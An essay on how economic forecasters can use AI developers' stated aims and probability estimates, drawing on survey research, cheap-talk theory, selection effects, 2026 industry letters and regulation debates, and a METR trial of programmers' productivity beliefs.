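### When one event decides every answer

A researcher who compares answers with outcomes, as Manski did, has to assume that the respondents' luck is mostly independent. One person loses a job while another unexpectedly finds one, and across thousands of people these surprises largely cancel out. If a thousand people each have an independent 60% chance of acting, the share who act will fall between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time.

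A common shock is a single event that changes the outcome for many respondents at once. In the extreme case Manski considers, one event leads everyone in the same position to act, or no one, even though each gave the best possible answer. He could not think of an event between the two surveys that would have affected the high-school leavers in this way.

A single shock could affect the plans of every frontier AI company. These companies depend on a small number of chip makers, often raise money from the same investors and answer to many of the same governments. A chip shortage, a loss of investor confidence or a new law could delay all of them in the same year. They also use similar technical methods. If those methods turn out to work poorly on long, open-ended tasks, every company that planned to automate such tasks will be late for the same reason. A shock can also be favourable, as when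 one company publishes a discovery that its rivals quickly copy.

Suppose five companies each have a 60% chance of releasing an accounting agent next year, and all five say they intend to. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that none succeeds is about 1%. If success depends entirely on whether one chip factory opens on time, that chance is 40%. The interviews would be the same in both cases. Even if the outcomes are independent, a forecast based on so few companies is uncertain, because there is about a one-in-three chance that fewer than three of them will release an agent.

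Interviewing more people does not solve the problem if they all work at the same few companies. Twenty engineers on one project may know different things about it, and their combined opinion may be better than any one engineer's. But the project will succeed or fail only once, so their answers can't be checked against twenty outcomes. For the same reason, a forecaster who hears "60%" from each of the five companies should not put three releases into an economic model. If the companies share one obstacle, the forecast should have two scenarios, one with five releases and one with none. The interviewer has to ask what the answers depend on to find out which kind of forecast is needed.

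### Why a percentage is worth more than a yes

Manski proposes asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose ten companies plan to release an agent, and five put their chance of doing so at 55% and five at 95%. All ten would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a forecaster could conclude only that between half and all of them should be expected to succeed. Their probabilities average 75%, and if the companies know the true odds, that is the share that should be expected to succeed. A shock that affects all of them could still push the actual share far from 75%.

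In the 1960s, government interviewers regularly asked American households whether they planned to buy a car or a refrigerator in the coming months. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, Juster (1966), an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, suspected that the answers were really judgments of probability. He thought people said they intended to buy when they considered a purchase likely enough that some form of yes would be more accurate than a no. He tested this idea on car buyers.

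The plain question had a serious weakness because people with no plan to buy made most of the purchases. Each was unlikely to buy, but there were many of them. Suppose 10% of households intend to buy a car and half of them do, while a tenth of the rest also buy one. Then 14% of all households buy a car, and nearly two-thirds of the buyers had said no. In Juster's data, purchases by people who had said no also accounted for most of the change in sales between periods, so a survey that treated all of these people alike missed most of what it was meant to predict. Juster also thought that some of the people who said yes were describing what they would like to do rather than what they were likely to do.

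In July 1964, US Census Bureau interviewers returned to about 800 households that had just answered the usual questions and handed them a card with eleven choices, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". In an earlier pilot study near Detroit, only the middle choice on the card had a number, "50-50", and suspiciously many people picked it. The new card gave odds for every choice, and the cluster in the middle disappeared.

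The interviewers went back in January 1965 to learn who had bought a car. The probabilities households had given explained about twice as much of the variation in purchases as their stated intentions did. Households that had given the same probability bought at the same rate whether or not they had also said they intended to buy. About 10% of the sample had answered "don't know" when asked whether they intended to buy, but all of them could give a probability.

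The probabilities people gave separated likely buyers from unlikely ones well, but were too low as a forecast of total sales. The mean probability of buying a car within six months was 12%, but 17% of households bought one. The gap would probably have been larger without the strikes of October and November 1964, which left new cars in short supply. Juster expected the shortage to hold purchases below what households had predicted.

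Juster's earlier book, *Anticipations and Purchases* (1964), gives further reason to be careful with wording. Juster compared groups of households that had received different versions of the question about buying plans. Two groups answered the same question about the next twelve months, but one also said what it would do if its income turned out higher or lower than expected. Fewer people in that group said yes to the main question, and those who did were more likely to buy. Thinking about what could change their plans apparently made people more careful about calling something a plan.

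Households that planned to buy "within six months" behaved much like households that had "definite plans" for the next twelve months. Both groups seemed fairly sure they would buy, and Juster concluded that the period mentioned in a question should not be taken as the probable date of purchase. An AI developer who says "within a year" may similarly be expressing confidence more than a schedule.

Economists largely ignored this work for a quarter of a century because most of them trusted only data on people's actual choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes how they changed their minds in the 1990s. People answered questions in percentages as willingly as any others and used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest five, although sceptics had predicted that they would refuse or say only 0, 50 or 100. There was some bunching at 50%, but not much. In psychologists'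 experiments, most people preferred to express their own beliefs in words and receive other people's as numbers, but nearly all were willing to give numbers if the situation called for it.

Words such as "likely" are hard to use as data because different people mean different things by them, and the same person may mean different things on different subjects. If two AI researchers, a professor and an engineer, both say in interviews that automated research is "likely" within five years, nobody can tell from that word whether they agree.

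Stating a belief as a percentage does not make the speaker better informed. Manski thinks it is often "implausible in the extreme" to assume that people know the true odds they face, since economists with large data sets disagree about the same odds. His example is the financial return to education, which teenagers are supposed to weigh when they decide whether to go to college. An AI researcher who puts the chance of a breakthrough at 40% does not have many similar breakthroughs to learn from. But because the belief is stated as a number, a forecaster can compare it with other people's beliefs and later with events.

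Interviewers also have to be clear about whether they want a prediction or a decision. Pollsters sometimes ask people whom they expect to vote for, and sometimes whom they would vote for if the election were held today. Manski shows that a rational voter can answer the two questions differently. So can a manager who has a new AI model awaiting safety tests. She may say that she wouldn't release it today, because there is a small chance that it has a dangerous flaw, but that she expects to release it by June, because she thinks the tests will probably find nothing. The first answer would mislead a forecaster, who needs to know what she expects to do.

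### When buying plans predict sales

Companies that sell consumer goods have relied on consumers' stated intentions for decades. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a study in which 70% to 90% of market-research clients said they regularly used purchase intentions. These intentions correlate imperfectly with later purchases. A family that fully intends to replace its car may lose an income or need a new roof. If the manufacturer brings out the new model late or interest rates rise, many families change their plans at the same time.

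In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) tested whether asking people what they intend to buy predicts sales better than assuming that next year's sales will resemble last year's. They used three sets of data on car buying in France and the United States and one on American subscriptions to wireless telephone services. They adjusted the stated intentions before forecasting from them. In one of their methods, they looked up what share of last year's "yes" and "no" groups had gone on to buy, and applied those rates to this year's answers.

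The researchers tried four methods, and all of them beat the simple projection of past sales on every data set, though one did so by only 3% on French cars. Averaging the forecasts from the different methods produced errors about a third smaller than the projection's.

The only earlier comparison, by Lee, Elango and Schnaars in 1997, had found that past sales predicted car and house purchases better than intentions did. Armstrong and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by applying each study's method to the other's data. Past sales still gave better forecasts on the earlier data, whichever method they used, and intentions still gave better forecasts on Armstrong's data. The earlier data came from a question with only three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), and the sales figures covered different households from the ones that had answered. Armstrong and colleagues suspected that one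 of these differences was responsible, but they could not prove it. On this evidence, intentions can improve a forecast when the questions are detailed and the researcher can follow the same people over time.

An older list by Armstrong gives six conditions under which intentions should predict well: the event is important to the respondent, the respondent makes the decision, the respondent has a plan, reports it correctly and is able to carry it out, and new information is unlikely to change the plan before the date in question. A family about to buy a car usually meets all six. A developer who intends to automate a profession clearly considers it important and may well have a plan. But the research may fail, and a company that learns something new from each model it trains will keep revising its plans. The interviewee may also have no say in what the company releases.

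The car forecasts are hard to copy mainly because they depend on past sales. Researchers could correct the French answers because they knew what earlier French respondents had gone on to buy. Nobody has sold the systems that AI developers are planning, so forecasters have no rate for converting stated intentions into systems built. Armstrong and his colleagues declined to draw any conclusion about new products for this reason. Market researchers sometimes borrow a rate from similar products, which works only to the extent that the products are similar. A forecaster could do the same with a company's earlier aims, but would have to judge whether last year's coding tool is a fair guide to next year's autonomous researcher.

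Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, found that even for new products, stated intentions were powerful indicators of later purchases once they had weighted the answers and combined them with other explanatory variables. They too thought that survey designers would learn more by asking for probabilities than for a yes or no.

### What companies plan to invest

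Large firms planning their investment are a closer comparison for AI companies than families buying cars, because their managers also commit money now to something that may pay off later. Since 1998, a quarterly survey run from Duke University has asked the chief financial officers of US companies by what percentage they expect their earnings, capital spending and other figures to change over the next twelve months. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) compared the answers with what the companies went on to do.

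Across the economy as a whole, planned growth in investment and actual growth over the following year had a correlation of 0.78, so differences in the plans account for about 60% of the variation in what happened. When finance chiefs expected earnings to grow by one percentage point more, actual investment over the next year grew by about 0.6 points more. The relationship also held for individual companies. The expectations added information that share prices, borrowing costs and past profits did not contain, so such surveys were evidently not the noise that some economists had taken them for.

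The same executives were much less reliable about the results. Gennaioli and colleagues could predict the errors in their earnings forecasts from public information, such as the company's recent profitability. This seems to be partly because executives expected recent trends to continue. In the sample of individual companies, the middle nine-tenths of forecasts ranged from a 25% fall in earnings to a 30% rise, while the middle nine-tenths of actual changes ranged from a 60% fall to an 85% rise. The narrower range is not a fault in itself, since nobody can foresee every surprise and good forecasts should therefore vary less than outcomes. But the executives could have avoided the predictable errors.

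A company has far more control over what it spends than over what it earns. This suggests that an AI developer's statement about next year's budget for chips and data centres deserves more weight than its statement about what the resulting models will be able to do. But the figure of 0.78 comes from averages over many companies, mostly in established businesses, and averaging partly cancels out individual surprises. A frontier AI company may also be planning to spend money it has not yet raised. The survey looked only twelve months ahead, and many of the aims that interest economists are further away than that.

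### Rewriting a vague question

An interviewer might ask, "Do you think you'll soon have an agent that can do a bookkeeper's job?" A forecaster who hears an honest yes still wouldn't know when the agent will arrive, whether it will be a prototype or a product on sale, or how confident the speaker is. The speaker may also be assuming that the company will get all the chips it has ordered.

A better version would be longer:

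"Suppose your company receives at least 90% of the computing power it has ordered for 2027, and no government blocks the product. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that by 31 December 2027 small businesses in the United States will be able to buy an accounting agent from you that passes this test? An outside accounting firm chooses fifty small businesses. The agent closes their books for three months in a row without help from a bookkeeper, and auditors find no more errors than in the books of fifty similar businesses that employ one."

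Suppose the developer says 70%. The interviewer then asks how likely it is that the conditions will be met, and what the chance of success would be if they were not. If the answers are 60% and 20%, the overall chance is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Although the developer sounded confident, their answers imply an overall chance of about 50%. It is worth also asking for the overall chance directly, before calculating it aloud from the other answers. If the developer says 80%, the answers contradict each other, and the interviewer can ask which one to change. Manski considers being able to check answers this way one of the main advantages of using probabilities instead of words.

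Forecasters can also use the conditions to identify risks that companies share. If developers at five companies all give a high probability of release if chips arrive on time and a low one if they don't, the five releases are likely to happen together or not at all. The forecast should then include the chance that the chips arrive once, rather than as five separate risks.

Since people are often poor at predicting when they will do something, the interviewer should repeat the question for other dates, such as the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. A developer who says 50% for 2027, 60% for 2028 and 65% for 2030 thinks the agent will probably either arrive quickly or meet some lasting obstacle. One who says 50%, 85% and 98% for the same dates expects it to work and is unsure only about the schedule. An economist would plan for a very different decade in each case. Manski recommends letting people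 give a range when their beliefs are too vague for an exact probability.

No single employee is likely to know all of this, so the interviewer can put each part of the question to the person who knows most about it, as long as everyone is asked about the same test and the same date.

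## Whether developers say what they believe

If a developer hears the long version of the question about the accounting agent and answers "70%", the forecaster knows exactly what the developer claims, but not whether the developer believes it. AI companies benefit a good deal from sounding confident, so a forecaster might decide to ignore what they say about their aims.

### The case for ignoring stated aims

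The case begins with the premise that AI companies need investors, staff and customers, which is hard to dispute. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, with revenue running at $65 billion a year.

The next premise is that bold aims attract all three groups. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as "boasting about" a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy. A company with a slightly better office assistant could not claim a market that size. Field lists "moonshot thinking", enormous salaries and research budgets among the things that draw researchers out of universities. A customer choosing software for the next five years would rather buy from a company that expects to lead.

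A company would state bold aims whether or not it believed in them, so a forecaster who hears them learns nothing about what the company believes.

Bold talk also puts some people off, however. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had fuelled public hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres. The bigger flaw in the argument is that a motive to exaggerate doesn't make announcements worthless. Some companies probably announce aims they don't believe in, but announcements are still evidence of belief unless those companies make them just as often as companies that do believe in their aims. Field accepts that the motive exists, but after his interviews he concluded that AI able to improve itself is "no longer safe to dismiss as promotional hype".

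### When costless statements carry information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it, and the listener cannot check it at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different.

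Their best-known example can be applied to an AI company that knows its chance of meeting a goal, while investors consider every figure from 0 to 100% equally likely. Investors want an accurate estimate, but the company wants them to believe a figure ten percentage points above the truth. It doesn't want them to believe anything higher, because badly disappointed investors would abandon it.

A company that gains from overstating its chances can't credibly give investors an exact percentage. If investors believed whatever they heard, a company with a 50% chance of success would say 60%. Investors would learn to subtract ten points, the company would add another ten, and soon investors would learn nothing from the figures.

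Investors can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose companies say only "long shot" or "promising", and investors understand these to mean a chance below or above 30%. Investors then expect the middle of each range, which is 15% for "long shot" and 65% for "promising". A company with a true chance of 20% would like investors to believe 30%. Since 15% is closer to 30% than 65% is, the company does best by saying "long shot", which is true. A company with a 50% chance wants investors to believe 60%, so it says "promising", which is also true. A company with a chance of exactly 30% wants investors to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so the dividing line is at 30%.

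A company can convey more when its interests are closer to those of investors. If it wanted investors to be one point too optimistic, it could use seven grades and investors could believe them all. If it wanted them to be 25 points too optimistic or more, its statements would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel also showed that talk can fail even between people with similar interests, because a speaker has no reason to be truthful if nobody listens.

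How much a forecaster can learn from a company's statements depends on whom the company is addressing. A company that tells a chip maker it will need twice as many chips in 2028 may have to pay for chips it cannot use, so it has little reason to exaggerate. A founder who needs another funding round to survive wants investors to be as optimistic as possible. A public claim that an agent will soon replace accountants may please investors but alarm legislators, which gives the company some reason not to exaggerate. Rough distinctions are also probably more trustworthy than exact figures. If a company calls automated research its main goal and household robots a distant hope, that ranking is probably informative even if the company's dates are not.

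### How far an announcement should move a forecast

A forecaster can express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose AI companies are considering 100 goals of similar difficulty and will meet 30 of them. They publicly announce 80% of the goals they will meet and 50% of the goals they will miss. That makes 24 announced goals that succeed and 35 that fail, so about 41% of announced goals succeed. An announcement should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a goal will be met from 30% to 41%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6.

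Companies don't announce the other 41 goals, and they meet only six of them, or about 15%. A forecaster who ignored all announcements would miss the difference between the 41% rate for announced goals and the 15% rate for unannounced ones.

A costly signal is an act or statement that would harm the interests of someone who did not believe what it implies. A company might turn down a profitable contract so that its best engineers can work on the goal, or spend heavily on chips for it. Suppose such an act is three times as likely if the company will meet the goal as if it will not. The original odds of 30 to 70 that it will meet the goal then become 90 to 70, or a chance of about 56%.

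If five executives at one company state the same aim, they are probably all repeating one decision about what to tell the public, so their five statements are little more evidence than one. The estimate should therefore stay close to 41%. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each executive would raise it to 82%, but that treats the statements as independent.

The ratio of 1.6 also combines two problems. Some companies that announce goals and miss them never believed in them, while others were sincere but wrong. If every company told the truth, only the dishonest announcements would disappear. An announcement can therefore be strong evidence that a company is pursuing an aim but weak evidence that it will succeed.

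### Sincere belief shaped by selection and culture

The people Field and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons why staff at frontier companies might honestly expect more from AI than other researchers do. One was that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for these companies.

Who chooses to work at AI companies can greatly skew interview results, even if nobody lies. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AI to automate their work within five years. Half of those 200 join frontier companies, and so do a tenth of the other 800. The companies then employ 100 researchers who expect automation and 80 who don't. An interviewer who got an honest answer from every one of them would find that 56% expected automation, compared with 20% of all researchers.

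Company culture may also strengthen the belief. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that leaders themselves raise worries about self-improving AI and encourage staff to think about them. All the participants from frontier companies reported regular internal discussions of the subject. This is some evidence against plain deceit, since a company that mentioned automated research only to impress investors would have less reason to discuss it among its own scientists. But it isn't conclusive, because leaders also have to inspire their staff.

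Academics are not a neutral standard either. The same study quotes a professor who called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where people assume that anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. A PhD student said that a researcher who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A frontier researcher said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. If these accounts are right, some academics are more optimistic in private than in public, and the views of companies and universities differ less than they appear to.

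People inside the companies may also know more. A former frontier researcher said that colleagues remembered the objections people had raised two and four years earlier, and had seen them turn out to be false. This experience is evidence, though interviews at leading companies are less likely to include people who worked on approaches that failed.

An interviewer could tell these explanations apart by questioning the same people before they join a company, a year later and after they leave. If selection is the main cause, recruits will already hold the company's view when they arrive. If culture is the cause, their views will move towards their colleagues' even on subjects where they have seen no new results. The difference matters because an anonymous interview may make someone who is lying franker but won't change a sincere believer's answer.

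### When companies warn about their own products

Listeners usually find a statement more credible when it seems to work against the speaker. OpenAI's September post about its research intern, for example, included some unflattering facts. According to Kahn, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI also admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. A company that cared only about impressing investors would probably have left these facts out.

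A larger test came on 28 July 2026, when employees of rival companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". It says progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

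Most of these people risked little by signing. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who signed it was also agreeing publicly with their employer. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. They may have feared some consequences, but they avoided most of them by staying anonymous.

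The letter is also a poor guide to what most staff think. According to a count that thezvi quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company, DeepMind. The rest may have disagreed, seen no need to sign, or never heard of the letter.

Some critics thought the signatories had understated their fears. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected to its opening, which describes a better future as possible but "not guaranteed", because he thinks experts really disagree about how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. A letter signed by more than a thousand people has to leave out whatever some of them reject. Individual signatories said more in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race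 towards an intelligence explosion", while Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. A forecaster can therefore learn more about what a signatory believes by reading that person's comment as well as the letter.

Sceptics ask why people who believe these warnings keep building. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names one possible reason in its title. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both slow down. Each still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, because it can win the market if the rival slows and would lose the market by slowing if the rival races. Companies that sincerely feared the danger would therefore keep racing while asking for a rule that binds everybody, but so would companies that only wanted to look responsible. A forecaster can infer little about a company's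 sincerity from the fact that it both warns and builds.

The calls for a common rule have become more specific. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday in September. On 30 November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, interpret such appeals as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves or one another. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A company risks less by asking for a law when Congress is unlikely to pass it.

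David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", proposed a harder test when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that did so for long would lose customers and staff to its rivals, so doing it would be strong evidence that the company believed its own warnings. But failing the test proves little, because a sincere company might also decide that slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

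Companies and their staff have made some sacrifices. After the July security incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, though it may have acted partly to limit the damage to its reputation. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on more powerful models while they investigated such incidents, and that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that this researcher believed the danger was real, but much weaker evidence about when AI research will be automated.

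### Advertising and regulatory capture

A developer's warning about its models can also advertise them. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had taught itself to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause and disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's code. These statements might worry a legislator but persuade the head of a software company to buy Claude.

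Sacks makes a different accusation, that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms turn regulation to their own advantage. In October 2025, while still in office, he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held it mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

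The mechanism Sacks describes is plausible because many compliance costs do not grow with company size. A $20 million certification would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annual revenue, but it might take all of a startup's money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need. The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might suffer most. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that both companies warn policymakers about such models and would benefit if the government scrutinized those models more closely.

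In August 2026 Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Kahn reports him saying that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Sacks answered that any regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn sided with Amodei on whether rules destroy competition, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. Other people who want regulation share some of Sacks's suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues for rules but does not want to leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI.

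The exemptions Amodei describes are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but a weaker one to the claim that it wants to protect its lead over other frontier companies, since a waiting period for all of them might keep them in their current order.

If Baker is right that Amodei's warnings hurt AI companies' business, Amodei has a commercial reason not to make them, which makes them more credible. Amodei denies that such warnings are the main reason the public dislikes AI, and blames a lack of trust instead. If he is right, his warnings hurt his business less and are weaker evidence of what he believes.

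The dispute matters less for an economic forecast than its intensity suggests, because a company can sincerely believe that automated research is close and also profit from the rules it recommends. Even if Sacks proved that Anthropic hoped to gain from regulation, a forecaster would still not know whether Amodei expects AI to automate research by 2028.

### Whether talk predicts conduct at all

Sociologists have also debated how far interviews can be trusted when nobody is lying. In their 2014 article *Talk Is Cheap*, Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan gave the name "attitudinal fallacy" to the mistake of inferring what people do from what they say about themselves. They argued that people's behaviour depends strongly on their situation, and that an interview is a different situation from the one the interviewer asks about.

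Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, describes a 1930s experiment in which Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and camping sites. Only one turned them away. Months later he asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and more than 90% of the answers were no. In later research on hiring, employers discriminated more than their answers had suggested. How people's words differ from their actions seems to depend on what they find easy to say. An AI executive might therefore promise an investor more than the company will do, and admit less to a regulator.

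Defenders of interviewing replied that what people say predicts what they do fairly well, though imperfectly. Tavory cites a review of many studies that found an average correlation of 0.52 between attitudes and later behaviour, which would mean that differences in attitude account for about 27% of the differences in behaviour. Opinion polls predict elections better, and Tavory says this is because naming a candidate to a pollster is similar to marking a ballot. Building an AI system is much less similar to answering an interview question, so interviews may predict what developers build less well than polls predict votes.

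Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, thought the dispute over whether attitudes match behaviour was too narrow, and saw no reason to judge interviews by that match. They use interviews mainly to learn how people classify the world, what they imagine and which ideals they hold. This defence is less helpful to a forecaster, who needs to know what companies will do, but it does apply to finding out what developers mean by a phrase such as "automated researcher".

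Tavory advises judging a transcript line by line. He trusts answers about how something happened, who was involved and what came next more than answers about why. He has the least trust in answers to hypothetical questions that people have never had to consider, such as how much they would pay to protect a national park. An AI researcher's account of last month's failed experiment should therefore count for more than a guess about a company with 900 times as much research labour, unless the researcher had already thought seriously about that scenario. Tavory also warns that people are tempted to present themselves in interviews as the heroes of their own stories. A founder may describe the company's future as if it depended only on the company's decisions, and not on suppliers, rivals and regulators.

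### When a stated aim changes its own chances

LaPiere's hotels also show that what people say can affect what happens. Tavory points out that a Chinese couple who heard that a hotel would refuse them would probably stay away, so the hotel would never have to decide. Black American travellers chose where to stay using the *Green Book*, a guide published from 1936 to 1966. Tavory says it relied on what businesses said about their policies. Many travellers avoided the places it left out, including some that might have admitted them.

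A company's announcement can work the same way. If a large AI company says it will sell an accounting agent in two years, investors may fund it, engineers who want to build it may apply for jobs, and smaller rivals may choose another market. Students may decide against accountancy, and the resulting shortage of accountants would make firms more eager to buy the agent. Tavory expects this effect to be strongest when a statement is public and formal, because more people then adjust their plans to it.

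An announcement can also change a company's chance of success, which gives a forecaster a second reason to change an estimate. Suppose an announcement reveals nothing about a company's beliefs but attracts enough money to raise its chance of success from 30% to 40%. The forecast should rise to 40% even if the company was bluffing. A confidential interview can reveal a belief without attracting money. Money can buy chips and staff, but it can't guarantee a discovery. If five companies announce the same aim, they may just bid up the price of the same chips and engineers.

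Developers' statements can also prompt government action that undermines forecasts based on them. Axios says the April announcement of Mythos jolted the Trump administration into a new role as the industry's gatekeeper. That summer the government restricted several systems. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Kahn reported that the British government then began to study how much losing access to frontier models would cost the economy. A forecaster who had taken the Mythos announcement as a sign of rapid adoption would have been right about the technology but might still have expected it on the market too soon.

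A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. If a company predicts that automated research will arrive in 2028 and governments respond by slowing it down, the research may arrive in 2031. Interviewers can avoid some of this confusion by asking separately how likely the company thinks arrival by 2028 would be if governments did nothing.

### Ways to get franker answers, and what they cost

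Anonymity makes people more candid, but it also makes it harder to hold them to their forecasts. They may still slant their answers to serve their own aims, since a researcher who wants stricter laws or owns shares in the company knows that officials and investors will read the results.

Former employees have no manager to please, but they may not be free to talk. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of frontier companies asked employers not to enforce agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns and for protection against retaliation. Former frontier researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had more mixed views on the path to automated research than current researchers did. Employees may become more candid after leaving, or doubters may be more likely to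 leave. With seven people in one group and four in the other, the difference may also be chance.

Field wants Congress to question chief executives and senior researchers under oath about AI that improves itself. Witnesses can be prosecuted for deliberately lying about facts under oath, so an oath would suit questions such as how much of a company's computing power goes to internal research. It can't do much about forecasts, because a sincere prediction that turns out to be wrong is not perjury. Witnesses who fear prosecution may also give vaguer answers on their lawyers' advice, and a televised hearing gives them and the politicians an audience to impress.

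Researchers could also compare private statements with public ones. If a company tells investors that its agents will replace most accountants and tells legislators that the agents will only assist accountants, at least one audience is getting a misleading picture. Internal budgets and messages would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or a leak, and leakers choose which documents to release. Second-hand reports are weaker evidence. Baker claimed to have heard from several people he trusted that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and without a recording or a named witness, a forecaster can make little use of either statement.

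Field's most practical proposal is for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to run a permanent programme of anonymised interviews with researchers at the top companies. The government would then hear what researchers expect separately from what their employers announce. Because the programme would be permanent, interviewers could ask the same questions every few months and see when answers change. If they kept a confidential record of who said what, they could also check each person's earlier forecasts without publishing names.

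Researchers would have to trust the government with that record, and companies would worry about their trade secrets. Some projects have so few people that a colleague might recognise an anonymous answer. The government can also restrict the companies' products, so researchers who want or fear restrictions would have a reason to slant their answers. CAISI could reduce this problem by asking mostly about recent work, such as how many of last week's experiments an agent ran without help, and by comparing the answers of people on the same team.

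## How developers' goals and estimates have compared with what happened

People can answer an interviewer honestly and still be wrong, even about the work they did last week. The size of these errors matters because some forecasters take a developer's estimate of how much AI speeds up research today and project it forward. In spring 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, knew of only one study, its own, that had compared such estimates with a measurement of the same people's work.

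### What sixteen programmers believed about their own speed

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who help maintain large open-source projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The trial tested how well skilled people judge AI's effect on their own work. It bears only indirectly on AI developers, because these programmers used AI tools and did not build frontier models.

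Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Anthropic models that were among the best then available. They noted how long each task took and usually recorded their screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took about two hours.

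Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The measurement is rough because the study had so few people, but METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, and even the low end is far from a 20% saving.

The programmers were reasonably good at judging time. Their predictions of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, and the trial relied on their own records of the hours they had worked. They went wrong only in estimating how long a task would have taken under the other condition, which nobody observes. Similarly, Friedman's 85-year-old knows that he takes a walk every day, but not how long he would have lived without it.

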